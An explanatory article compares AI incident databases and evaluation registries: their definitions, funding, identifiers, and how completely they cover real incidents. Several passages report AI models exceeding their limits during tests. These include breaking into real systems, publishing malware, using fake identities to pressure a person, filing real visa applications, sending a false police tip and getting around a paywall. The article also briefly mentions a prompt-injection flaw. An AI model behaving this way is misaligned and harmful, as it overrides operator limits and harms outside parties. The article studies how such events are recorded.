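# Concentration and competition among AI incident databases and evaluation registries

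## What AI incident databases and evaluation registries are

An AI incident database is a collection of records about events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. An evaluation registry is a shared collection of results from tests of AI systems, with details of how the testers ran each one. Nobody keeps an official global register of either. Nonprofits, volunteers, companies and public bodies each keep their own, using their own definitions. Very little has been published on whether one organization would do this better than many.

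### Incidents, near misses, hazards and vulnerabilities

Many researchers now use a definition of an AI incident published in May 2024 by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be an injury to someone's health, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm, and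 many children ended up in foster care.

Editors have to choose whether to record harm to several families as one incident or as one for each family, so a raw count of records is a poor guide to the amount of harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched one database for conversations in which US users sought help over suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. They found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The two from 2024 were individual suicides, but the 12 from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few of them were composite accounts covering many users.

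A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The standard example is Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The AI Incident Database lists this as Incident 8 because its editors' working definition includes any "alleged harm or near harm event". It would not count as an incident under the OECD's definition, which requires harm to have occurred.

The OECD calls something that could plausibly lead to an incident a hazard. One entry in its monitor covers a news article about the funding of AI software for autonomous combat jets and drones. It counts as a hazard because injury or death is a credible result, but nobody has reported any yet. A hazard can exist even if nothing has gone wrong, unlike a near miss, in which something goes wrong but no harm follows.

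A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, whether or not it has harmed anyone. In the post *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar, the founder of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), mentions a flaw in the tool GPT Academic. An attacker could run code on the host computer by planting instructions in text that the language model reads, a technique called prompt injection. AVID's *Database* defines a vulnerability as a recurring failure mode and a report as one concrete occurrence with evidence. The GPT Academic flaw is listed as a report because AVID's maintainers have paused new vulnerability records until the field agrees on what an AI vulnerability is.

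The boundaries of these terms are contested. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object that one repository lists smog from the gas turbines of an xAI data center as an AI incident, although no AI application produced the smog. They may be right about common usage, but the OECD's definition includes environmental harm caused indirectly by developing an AI system, which arguably covers a data center's exhaust. Two editors could therefore classify the case differently while each following a published rule.

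### Why other industries keep such records

People who build AI incident databases usually cite aviation as an example. When investigators find out why one plane crashed, every airline that flies the same model can act on it, and a near miss can teach the same lesson without any deaths. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) describes several American systems built on this idea. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes confidential reports from pilots, flight attendants and mechanics, and holds more than a million of them. A Federal Aviation Administration system lets users query 11 safety databases at once.

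Turri and Dzombak attribute much of the participation in the pilots' reporting system to its confidentiality, and suggest that an anonymous channel might encourage AI developers to report incidents too.

Mengesha and colleagues credit systematic monitoring with safety gains in aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, but they state this as background and do not measure it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a more specific finding, that fewer miners got hurt after US mine operators had to report on safety to their investors. That is evidence for making companies publish, which is a stronger measure than having a volunteer write up a newspaper story.

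Turri and Dzombak point out another weakness in the aviation comparison. Failures in the older industries often trace back to a faulty physical part that many machines share, while AI failures up to 2022 tended to depend on the particular system and its setting. This difference is probably smaller now, because billions of people use general-purpose AI systems and, as Paeth and colleagues observe, a widely used system can fail many people in nearly the same way. The main AI incident databases also lack the government mandate that aviation's databases have, though a few laws now require some AI developers to report serious incidents to authorities.

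The other model comes from software security, where the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known software flaw a permanent number, so that a vendor and a hospital in different countries can be sure they mean the same flaw. CVE was an inspiration for both the AI Incident Database and AVID.

### Four databases and who pays for them

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has collected reports since 2018. The Responsible AI Collaborative, an American nonprofit, runs it, and human editors decide what to include. Its funding has come from donations, grants such as the $100,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended, and, since January 2026, corporate sponsors. It was active in September 2026, when its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page displayed Incident 1697.

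An expert group at the OECD develops the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Software rather than editors selects its entries from the news. Its first phase began in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page, and Allmendinger and colleagues were still collecting new data from it in September 2026.

AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is a repository that covers disputes as well as harms. The AI Incident Database's *Related Work* page lists it as Charlie Pownall's project. Volunteers do part of the work. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of more than 25 who met at least every two weeks to develop a new way of classifying harms. On its front sheet, AIAAIC calls itself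 independent, names no funder and keeps some of its data for "Premium members". Allmendinger and colleagues also drew on it in September 2026.

Unlike the other three, AVID mostly records flaws and test failures. Majumdar's *Introducing AVID v0.1* announced the database with 13 vulnerabilities and five reports. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, another American nonprofit, now runs it. After a quiet period, the maintainers relaunched it in early 2026 with 277 new reports, and Majumdar promised a release every week or two. It is unclear whether they kept that pace into late 2026 or who funds the database.

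These are small sums for records that other people now rely on. In *Funding the AIID*, an appeal by the database's founder, McGregor (2026) reports that hosting costs jumped in December 2025. In November, users (or possibly AI agents) had transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times. McGregor doubts that philanthropy suits routine maintenance and hopes instead for money from companies that sell risk and compliance services. In return, sponsors get early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database".

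That last phrase might worry a reader who cares about independence. Trustible (2026), the AI governance software company that leads the first group of sponsors, promises to have no part in deciding which incidents are included or how editors assess them. The two statements are compatible if "development" means software and features, but they are harder to reconcile if it comes to include the choice of fields, because facts that have no field would not be recorded.

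Some databases disappear, and new ones continue to be created. When Agarwal and Nene surveyed the field, a fifth project, an interactive map called "Where in the World is AI?", had not been updated since 2021 and its database was no longer accessible. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes a registry for failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. It would require details of how each failure happened that the general databases leave optional or omit.

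### How an evaluation result comes about

Evaluation registries, by contrast, hold the results of tests that somebody chose to run. A result consists of the model, the test, the settings and the score. The tester picks a test and a particular version of a model. A test is a set of tasks plus a rule for grading the answers. The settings include how the tester words the instructions, whether the model may search the web or run code, how long it may work, how many attempts it gets and whether its safeguards are switched on. The tester then runs the tasks, grades the outputs and reduces the grades to a score, often a percentage.

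A score is hard to use without its settings, such as how many attempts the model gets at each question. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly on a single attempt, and a 20% chance on each of another 50. With one attempt per question, its expected score is 55%. If it gets five independent attempts and a question counts as solved when any of them is correct, its chance of solving a question rises from *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. That is almost 100% for the easy questions and about 67% for the hard ones, so the expected score rises to about 84%.

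If a model scores above 70% only when it gets several attempts per question, a rival that scores 70% with one attempt is better on a like-for-like basis, but a table showing only the two percentages would rank the rival second. Chance also affects scores. If a test's 100 questions are a random sample of those that could have been asked, a score of 55% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way at the 95% confidence level, so a three-point lead means very little.

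One entry in AVID, for example, covers Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The tester ran it through garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, using a probe that disguises text by encoding it in Base64. The entry's one-line description identifies the model and the test. The settings and score appear only in the full record, if the tester entered them.

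Several kinds of organization publish such results, and people tend to confuse them. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on a test, which usually doesn't help explain why some models score higher than others. A results repository, such as Every Eval Ever, stores results from many testers in a shared collection with a common format, and need not rank anything. A testing body, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, runs the tests itself and may publish everything it finds or almost nothing. An organization can fall into more than one category. AVID, which files scanner results alongside software flaws, is already part incident database and part results repository.

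A test sometimes produces an incident record as well as a score. In the summer of 2026, the UK institute asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), after its first attempts failed, the model created fake identities to pressure a real person on the developer platform GitHub into approving malware.

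### Who wants the record published

Companies sometimes publish incidents that embarrass them. Anthropic disclosed that episode itself, and the same month it disclosed another in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, so the incident is a fair example of a near miss.

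As far as anyone can measure, companies do not report most of their own AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies that had built or deployed the systems. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and in half the cases the filings did not mention even that type of risk, before or after the incident. The law requires filings to include only what a reasonable investor would find important, so the 2% leaves out anything a company admits in a blog post or technical report. Abercrombie and colleagues explain that where no law or reporting standard applies, a developer who admits a harm takes on legal, financial and reputational risk and gets little in return. The OECD started its monitor from press reports because many incidents never become public any other way.

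A developer whose model comes top of a well-known test will want everyone to see the result, unlike an incident, and will often submit it without being asked. But a low score is as unwelcome as an incident, and a high score on a test of hacking skill is awkward to advertise. In general, the keeper of an incident database has to look for records that the companies concerned would rather not see published, while the keeper of a leaderboard receives scores from developers, who have usually chosen which ones to submit.

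## What it means for a record system to be single or multiple

Besides finding records, keepers assign identifiers, the permanent labels that let different databases refer to the same incident, flaw, model or test. They set the schema, the agreed list of fields that a record must or may contain, and run the intake, the channel through which reports or results arrive. They also store the records, analyze them and publish them.

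One organization can do all five jobs, but a system can also be single for some jobs and multiple for others. The CVE program keeps a single list of numbers but lets hundreds of companies and agencies assign them. Every Eval Ever has one schema and one store but many contributors, while the Federal Aviation Administration's search system lets users search separate databases from a single page. If each of the five jobs can be single or multiple, there are 32 possible arrangements, so calling a system "centralized" doesn't specify which one it has.

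Even a single record can be the work of several organizations. *Incident 1201* in the AI Incident Database (AIID) covers criminals who used Anthropic's Claude models for extortion and ransomware. AIID assigned the number, and one of its editors, Daniel Atherton, handled the entry. Software applied the risk categories, which come from an MIT taxonomy. Anthropic and two cybersecurity news sites wrote the three reports listed in the entry.

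### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted a real US government form. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 visa applications there. A department spokesman quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* said that none were processed because all were incomplete.

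Anthropic described four types of unintended behavior and acknowledged that some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. It did not name the outside organizations because some had asked it not to, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave the failed practice form as an example without identifying the agency that received the real one. In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), a State Department official named the department and gave the number of applications. Journalists combined these details with the cause, which Anthropic had published.

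Anthropic reported the incident through several channels from the start. It contacted the State Department on October 8, briefed the White House, notified the other agencies involved and published its report on October 9. The White House responded by declaring such disclosures mandatory for all AI companies, but this did not merge any of the channels. There is no public account of Anthropic sending a report to an incident database. AIID's editors or the OECD's software would have to find the story in the news or on the company's website.

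It's unclear whether they have done so. Web searches turned up no entry for the visa applications in AIID or the OECD's monitor, though either one, or AIAAIC, may have an entry under a title that doesn't mention visas. AIID does cover events of this kind. Its editors put the UK AI Security Institute's own report of a misbehaving agent in the same record as the press coverage. The organizations directly involved probably still have the most detailed evidence about the visa applications. Anthropic has been reviewing transcripts of its tests, and the State Department presumably has the forms.

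Whether the event belongs in a database depends on the schema. Twenty visa applications that nobody processed did very little harm, so the OECD's monitor might list them as a hazard or leave them out, while AIID's rule on near harm gives an editor more discretion. In October, three US agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. Hoefer thinks the applications look a lot like a control incident, which seems right.

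The event has no public identifier either. Anthropic and the department may each have internal numbers for it, but these would be of little use to anyone else. Matching the accounts by date is risky too. PJ Media puts 19 of the applications in August 2025 and the other in May 2026. Curi and colleagues report 19 in August and one in May without giving a year, while Hoefer writes "Across May and August", which suggests that all of them date from 2026. A program that matched records by date could easily create two records, even though a person reading the three articles can see that they describe the same event.

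Somebody also has to decide how many identifiers to issue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), a paper by three members of the AIID team, introduced the idea of a variant, an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already on file. An editor using that rule would probably give the visa applications a single identifier, although a consular official would have good reason to count them as 20.

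An earlier set of events has entries in both databases, but the entries don't match. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. The AI Incident Database's *Anthropic* page lists at least two of these break-ins under separate numbers. In Incident 1627, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company whose web domain matched that of a fictional target. In Incident 1628, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

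The OECD's monitor grouped the break-ins differently. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) covers all three in a single entry, and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), from September 1, also covers all three. Adding up the records would give at least four for three break-ins. The dates also differ. AIID dates both of its incidents to the day of the disclosure, while the OECD's September entry puts the break-ins between April and July.

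A shared identifier would solve most of the problem of linking separate accounts of the same incident. If Anthropic had put the same number on its notice to the State Department and its public report, anyone could have linked the two without guessing. But the number would also have revealed which agency was involved as soon as the department published its own account, and some of the affected organizations had asked not to be named. A confidential register of numbers could protect them, but it would hide the link from anyone without access to the register.

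This problem doesn't come up when the affected party wants to go public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the Philadelphia police named their website and gave the date of the false murder tip, July 18, and the dates when Anthropic found it and told them. These details are enough to match their account to Anthropic's without an identifier.

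Analysis and publication can fail even if the other four jobs go well. The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data* describes Claude getting around a paywall in Georgia to collect total vote counts for a statistics project. Anthropic told the Georgia secretary of state's office and the White House, but neither published the incident in the three weeks before the public found out. A source told Axios that federal officials had urged the state office to disclose it and that the office had not.

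### The case for one body

The most direct argument for a single international body comes from an advocate who later joined AIAAIC. The advocate argued that merging would end duplication and confusion, that a broad set of funders would reduce bias, and that a bigger organization could cope as incidents become more frequent.

Staff at several organizations duplicate work by reading the same news and writing up the same events, and a newcomer has no easy way of knowing which database suits their purpose. The July break-ins show what can happen when a researcher simply combines two databases. But a merger would save little work if the databases mostly hold different incidents. A shared identifier, or one search page covering every database, would be easier than a merger and would still help newcomers while leaving the organizations separate.

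The premise about funding is weaker. A body funded by many countries would depend less on any one donor, and AIID's reliance on grants and corporate sponsors shows why somebody might want that. But a separate database can also raise money from many sources, so this supports broad funding rather than merging. A single body could even make bias worse. If its funders included governments that didn't want their own welfare or policing algorithms listed, no other database would exist to record what it left out. The present databases have different backers, so pressure on one doesn't automatically reach the rest.

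The volume of records is rising. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that AIID added 148 incident numbers from May to July 2026. The earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists numbers 1153 to 1253 for August to October 2025, a total of 101, so the later count is about 47% higher. Both figures count what the editors added, which depends partly on how much time they had, so the true number of incidents could have grown faster or slower.

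It's less clear that merging would help with this. If four teams of three became one team of 12, they would gain capacity only from the work they no longer duplicated. The existing databases have found other ways to save labor, such as the OECD's automated selection and AIID's variants. Specialization might help more than merging, since a team that reads Portuguese or understands medical devices will probably handle its own cases faster than a general editor. A larger body could hire such specialists too, but only if it had more money than the separate teams have now.

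### Natural monopoly and network effects

Economists have a more general argument for one supplier. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. In symbols, *C*(*a* + *b*) < *C*(*a*) + *C*(*b*) however the output is divided, where *C*(*q*) is the cost of producing *q* units. The usual cause is a high fixed cost that every supplier would have to pay. Water companies are the textbook case, because a second network of pipes under the same street would be very expensive and deliver the same water.

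Whether one incident database would cost much less than several depends on how much of the cost is fixed. Suppose a database costs $500,000 a year to run before anyone writes a record, each record costs another $100, and there are 2,000 incidents to cover. One body would spend $700,000. Four bodies splitting the incidents equally would spend $2.2 million in total, more than three times as much.

Now suppose that the fixed cost is only $50,000 and each record costs $1,000, because an editor has to read the sources and argue about the classification. One body would spend $2.05 million, and four that split the records would again spend $2.2 million, which is only 7% more. These figures are invented, but they show that the argument is strong for a database that software fills, where most of the expense is building and maintaining the software, and weak for one that relies on careful human editing.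 If four human-edited databases all covered the same 2,000 incidents, though, they would spend $8.2 million, so overlap matters much more than fixed costs for databases of this kind.

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as other people use it, as a telephone does. Shared identifiers have a strong network effect. If *n* databases each use their own numbers, translating between every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables, or six for four databases and 45 for ten. If they all link their records to one common list, ten databases need only ten tables. A common schema has a similar advantage, because a researcher can combine records without guessing whether two fields called "severity" mean the same thing.

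Intake has a weaker network effect. A well-known database attracts more submissions, which make it more useful and better known, but a person who reports to one body can usually report to another. Analysis has hardly any network effect. A good study of chatbot harms doesn't lose value when somebody publishes a second one, and may gain value if the two agree.

The economic case is therefore much stronger for a single list of identifiers than for a single organization that does everything. That case is incomplete, though, because lower cost doesn't guarantee good service. Governments usually regulate natural monopolies because a supplier without rivals has less reason to maintain quality or offer fair terms, but no regulator oversees the fees or editorial standards of a nonprofit incident database. Network effects can also favor the first entrant, even if a later one does the job better.

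### The case for several bodies

McGregor and colleagues at AIID wrote in 2022 that no single database can index all the world's AI incidents and issues, where an issue is a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. They still wanted incident data to be shared, and announced that they were adapting AIID's software for federation, in which separately run databases exchange records. They also planned an identifier for use across several linked databases. Federation has progressed slowly since then. Their argument still carries some weight because they run a leading database and could have argued that all incident data should be sent to them.

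No single database can index everything, but this doesn't justify having several organizations, because several databases can't index everything either. One organization could combine multiple intake with single storage by opening offices in many countries, taking confidential as well as public reports, and keeping the results in one place.

Some people wouldn't report to a single international body. Some organizations affected by Anthropic's models asked the company not to name them, and the Georgia office reportedly resisted disclosure even when the White House asked for it. A victim might trust its own regulator's confidential scheme but refuse to report to an international body that also publishes. Separate record keepers would probably receive reports that a single body wouldn't, unless that body had legal powers in every country or a remarkable reputation.

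Another argument is that the databases serve different purposes. Someone defending a computer network needs the technical details of a flaw quickly, and may want them kept secret until there is a fix. Someone studying AI and public services wants to know who was affected and whether the problem keeps happening, and needs records that anyone can cite. Hoefer explains that the US agencies' October guidance makes a related distinction between cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information, and control incidents, which the AI system causes. The visa applications involved no hacking or compromised system, so a database of software vulnerabilities would have had nothing to file, even though the event was relevant to general safety.

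However, a single event can be relevant to both purposes, as Hoefer acknowledges. When Mythos 5 published its malicious package, it acted outside its limits and compromised real companies' systems. If security and general safety had separate databases, both would need a record of the event, or one would be incomplete. A single organization could instead keep one record with a restricted technical part and a public summary. This would suit most users, provided that the staff who protect the restricted part didn't also decide how much to publish. That condition is a serious one because security agencies tend to prefer silence.

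The remaining argument for having multiple record systems is that they expose each other's mistakes. In the visa case, someone who read only PJ Media would have no reason to doubt that 19 of the applications dated from August 2025 until they saw a second account. Similarly, if two registries publish different results for the same model on the same test, readers know to check the settings, whereas a single registry's error could go uncorrected for years.

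Rival databases can check each other only if they have separate sources and somebody compares them. Ghaffary's article on Anthropic's disclosure and the one in NDTV Profit, for example, are both Bloomberg copy and share whole paragraphs. If one database drew on the first article and a rival drew on the second, they would agree even if Bloomberg was wrong.

Suppose that *n* databases each estimate something, such as the share of incidents that involve chatbots, with a typical error of *σ*, and that any two databases' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. A standard statistical formula gives the typical error of their average as *σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). With four databases whose errors are uncorrelated, averaging halves the error. If the databases draw mostly on the same newspapers and the correlation is 0.8, averaging reduces the error by only 8%.

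## How complete several incident databases are together

A database's completeness is the share of real incidents it has recorded. If *N* incidents happened and the database has records of *n* different ones, its completeness is *n*/*N*. If two databases record *n*₁ and *n*₂ incidents, and *m* of these appear in both, their combined completeness is (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − *m*)/*N*, which counts each shared incident once. Averaging several databases does not correct for incidents that none of them recorded.

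The number of entries differs from *n* because entries can include duplicates, hazards and general articles about trends. *N* is also unknown, so when a database doubles in size, it may have become more complete, or incidents may have become twice as common.

An incident counts towards a database's completeness even if its record has little detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) observes that public databases usually lack sensitive details that an investigator would need to find the cause, such as an AI agent's reasoning before it acted.

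### How incidents get lost

Mengesha and colleagues describe how an incident reaches a public database as a funnel with six stages. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system and make a lasting record. Then the record has to reach somebody who reports it (disclosure), a database has to pick up the report (capture), and the event has to fit that database's definition of an incident (scope).

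One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes, in a country where English isn't the main language. A report of this harm could be lost at almost any stage before it reaches a database. Rejected applicants can't see that their neighbors were rejected too, and will probably blame their own incomes rather than the software. The lender has no reason to publish its logs and might delete them when it replaces the model. Even if a local newspaper ran the story, a database editor who reads only English would probably miss it.

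*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at the other extreme. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. AIAAIC includes the incident, which was very likely to reach a database because it had an identifiable victim, an obvious machine error and coverage in the English-language press.

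An incident is recorded only if it gets through all six stages, so the chances at each stage multiply. If incidents had an independent 90% chance of getting through each stage, about 53% would be recorded. At 70% per stage, about 12% would. A new database that reads the same news as the old ones improves the odds only at capture and scope. It can't record harms that nobody noticed, or that a company noticed and kept to itself.

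### Human submissions and automated news feeds

AIID and the OECD's monitor, AIM, both collect news reports, but AIID depends on people to submit them. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and 123 named contributors had made 84% of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to cover other languages. Editors then decide which articles belong and group them by event, which reduced the submissions to 1,460 incidents.

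AIM draws on Event Registry, a commercial news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD, a small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and AIM uses the most common label. Finally, software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and another model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them. By mid-2026 AIM contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

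AIM is more than six times as big as AIID counting only incidents, and about ten times as big counting hazards too. AIM does cover more, because software can get through far more news than 123 volunteers can, but that explains only part of the difference.

One problem is that AIM can record the same incident more than once, because it gathers articles about an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. If a chatbot gives a man dangerous advice in March, his family sues in June and a court rules the following January, AIM could easily have three entries, while an AIID editor would normally add the later articles to the first incident. The four-day limit may also explain why AIM has a second entry, from September, for the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July.

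Incident databases often record harms late. For some of the incidents they studied, Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date the database gave the record, and the median gap was 117 days. Such delays make the most recent months look safer than they were. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a statistical correction, similar to the one epidemiologists use when the latest cases of a disease have not yet been reported.

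AIM also includes what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, which are articles about a pattern of harm rather than one event. When they searched AIM for chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm, they found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives, one entry remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

AIID's 12 matching records for 2025 included six individual cases. The other database has six times as many incidents overall, but its 77 entries included only three individual cases on this subject. These numbers are tiny, and AIID's six include suicidal thoughts as well as acts, so they don't establish that AIID is more complete in general. Together, the two databases hold between six and nine individual cases for that year, depending on how many they share.

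### AIAAIC and the study of labor

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 905 incidents in AIAAIC in May 2024, when AIID had 657. AIAAIC's broader scope includes cases such as scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions, which they consider outside the OECD's definition of an incident. AIAAIC is narrower in another way, because its definition requires an event that "becomes public" and so excludes harms that stay private.

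The two databases had only six fields in common: an ID, a headline, a description, a date, and the names of the system's developer and deployer. AIAAIC also recorded countries and sectors, while AIID recorded who was harmed. AIAAIC gives some dates only to the month or year. A researcher therefore has to rely mostly on the wording to tell whether two entries describe the same event.

Differences in fields can badly distort a comparison between databases. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) used AIM's label for affected stakeholders to select incidents involving American workers between January 2023 and August 2024, and found 600. AIID had no such label, so Ledford searched the articles behind its 721 incidents for words such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace", read the matches and kept 57 incidents in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk.

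AIM's total of 600 and the AIID's 57 aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that AIM covers labor ten times as well. AIM marked 35% of its 600 as future threats, which leaves about 390. Its "workers" label also covers people who build AI systems, whereas Ledford excluded hiring and firing at AI companies from the AIID set. The AIID search, however, went back further than 2023, which should have raised its total. Ledford didn't check how many of the 57 were among the 600, which would have been more useful to know than either total.

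### How much the databases share

Nobody appears to have published a count of the incidents that AIID, AIM and AIAAIC share. Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and AIM "likely" draw on substantially overlapping sources, but they didn't measure the overlap. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes AIID and AIAAIC as drawing mainly on news and trade media. Those two databases almost certainly share some incidents, because AIAAIC had submitted 25 of AIID's 657 incidents by May 2024.

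Allmendinger and colleagues came closest to an answer. They pooled all three databases in September 2026, dropped AIM entries that described no actual harm and merged records of the same incident. They linked records that shared a web article or an AIID number, and used a language model to compare the remaining entries that had similar wording and nearby dates. This left 9,001 incidents, of which 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC combined. Incidents that AIM shared with either database were counted under AIID or AIAAIC, so the other 6,129 came from AIM alone.

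AIM's apparent two-thirds share of everything on record may be too high, because the 6,129 also include any duplicates the model failed to recognize. The model was instructed to keep records separate when unsure, since wrongly merging two would erase an incident. That rule is sensible, but it leaves duplicates that inflate the total. The model also mostly compared records dated within 45 days of each other, so it could fail to link a harm to a lawsuit that AIM recorded as a new event six months later.

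AIID's numbering had reached about 1,700 in September 2026. If AIID and AIAAIC, the two human-edited databases, together had 2,872 different incidents, AIAAIC must have contributed roughly 1,200 that AIID lacked, or about 40% of the total. Some of these will be controversies that AIID's editors would have turned down, and others may be unrecognized duplicates, but it still seems very unlikely that the two lists are near copies of each other.

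### Estimating what every database missed

If somebody published the overlap between the databases, it would be possible to estimate the total number of incidents with capture-recapture, a standard method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch more and see how many have marks. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

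Two databases can serve as the two catches. The share of the second database that also appears in the first, *m*/*n*₂, estimates the first database's completeness, *n*₁/*N*. Setting these equal gives *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. Suppose one database has 1,000 incidents, another has 2,000, and they share 500. The first contains a quarter of the second, so it should contain about a quarter of all incidents, and the estimated total is 4,000. Together the databases have 2,500 different incidents, which would make them about 63% complete.

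Epidemiologists use the same method to correct disease counts. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 paper on it but don't apply the method to incident databases.

In the pooled data from Allmendinger and colleagues, the estimated total number of incidents depends heavily on how much the databases overlap. AIID and AIAAIC together form one list of 2,872 incidents, and AIM forms another of 6,129 plus however many it shares with the first. If the two lists share 2,000 incidents, the estimated total is about 11,700. It rises to about 20,500 if they share 1,000, and to about 38,000 if they share 500.

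None of these estimates would be very reliable, because the method assumes that an incident's chance of being on one list is unrelated to whether it is on the other. That assumption can't hold for databases that draw on the same newspapers. Suppose that 10,000 incidents occur and only 3,000 reach the press. One database picks up 1,000 of the 3,000 at random and another picks up 2,000. The expected overlap is 1,000 × 2,000 / 3,000, or about 667, and the formula then gives an estimate of 3,000 incidents instead of 10,000.

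The formula correctly estimates the roughly 3,000 incidents in the press but leaves out the other 7,000. The two databases together hold about 2,333 different incidents, so they would appear to be 78% complete when they actually contain 23% of all incidents.

News-based databases probably don't choose at random even from the incidents the press reports, because both databases are more likely to include a famous case than an obscure one. If this shared preference raised the overlap from 667 to 900, the estimate would fall to about 2,200, which is too low even for the number of incidents in the press.

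Other errors push the estimate up. If the lists of 1,000 and 2,000 share 500 incidents but a researcher recognizes only 300 of the matches, the estimate rises from 4,000 to about 6,700. Duplicate entries also raise the estimate because they inflate a list's length. Databases that deliberately covered different countries would share very few incidents, so the formula would greatly overestimate the total.

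A third database would help somewhat, because with three lists statisticians can estimate whether two of them tend to include the same incidents, and adjust for it. But if all three depend on the press, statisticians can't use the overlaps to estimate how many incidents the press never covered.

### Checking against official counts

Counts from people who don't rely on journalists are a better check on completeness, where they exist. The US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. The total of 1,558 is more than the 1,460 incidents that AIID had recorded worldwide, on every subject, since it began. An editor might reasonably leave out many of these reports, because most of the crashes damaged property rather than injuring people, some crashes have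 more than one report, and a crash doesn't prove that the software was at fault. Even so, AIID can contain only a fraction of the events that its definition would allow.

Coverage of fraud looks worse. In one count, 21 AIID records covered deepfake investment scams affecting Americans in 2025, while the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one AIID record can cover a scam with many victims. The complaints are also incomplete. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

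AIID covers rare, dramatic harms much better. For 2024, it had six records of wrongful arrests that followed a facial recognition error, while the American Civil Liberties Union had documented two. AIID is a reasonable starting point for studying such arrests, although either list can include a case only after it reaches a court or a reporter.

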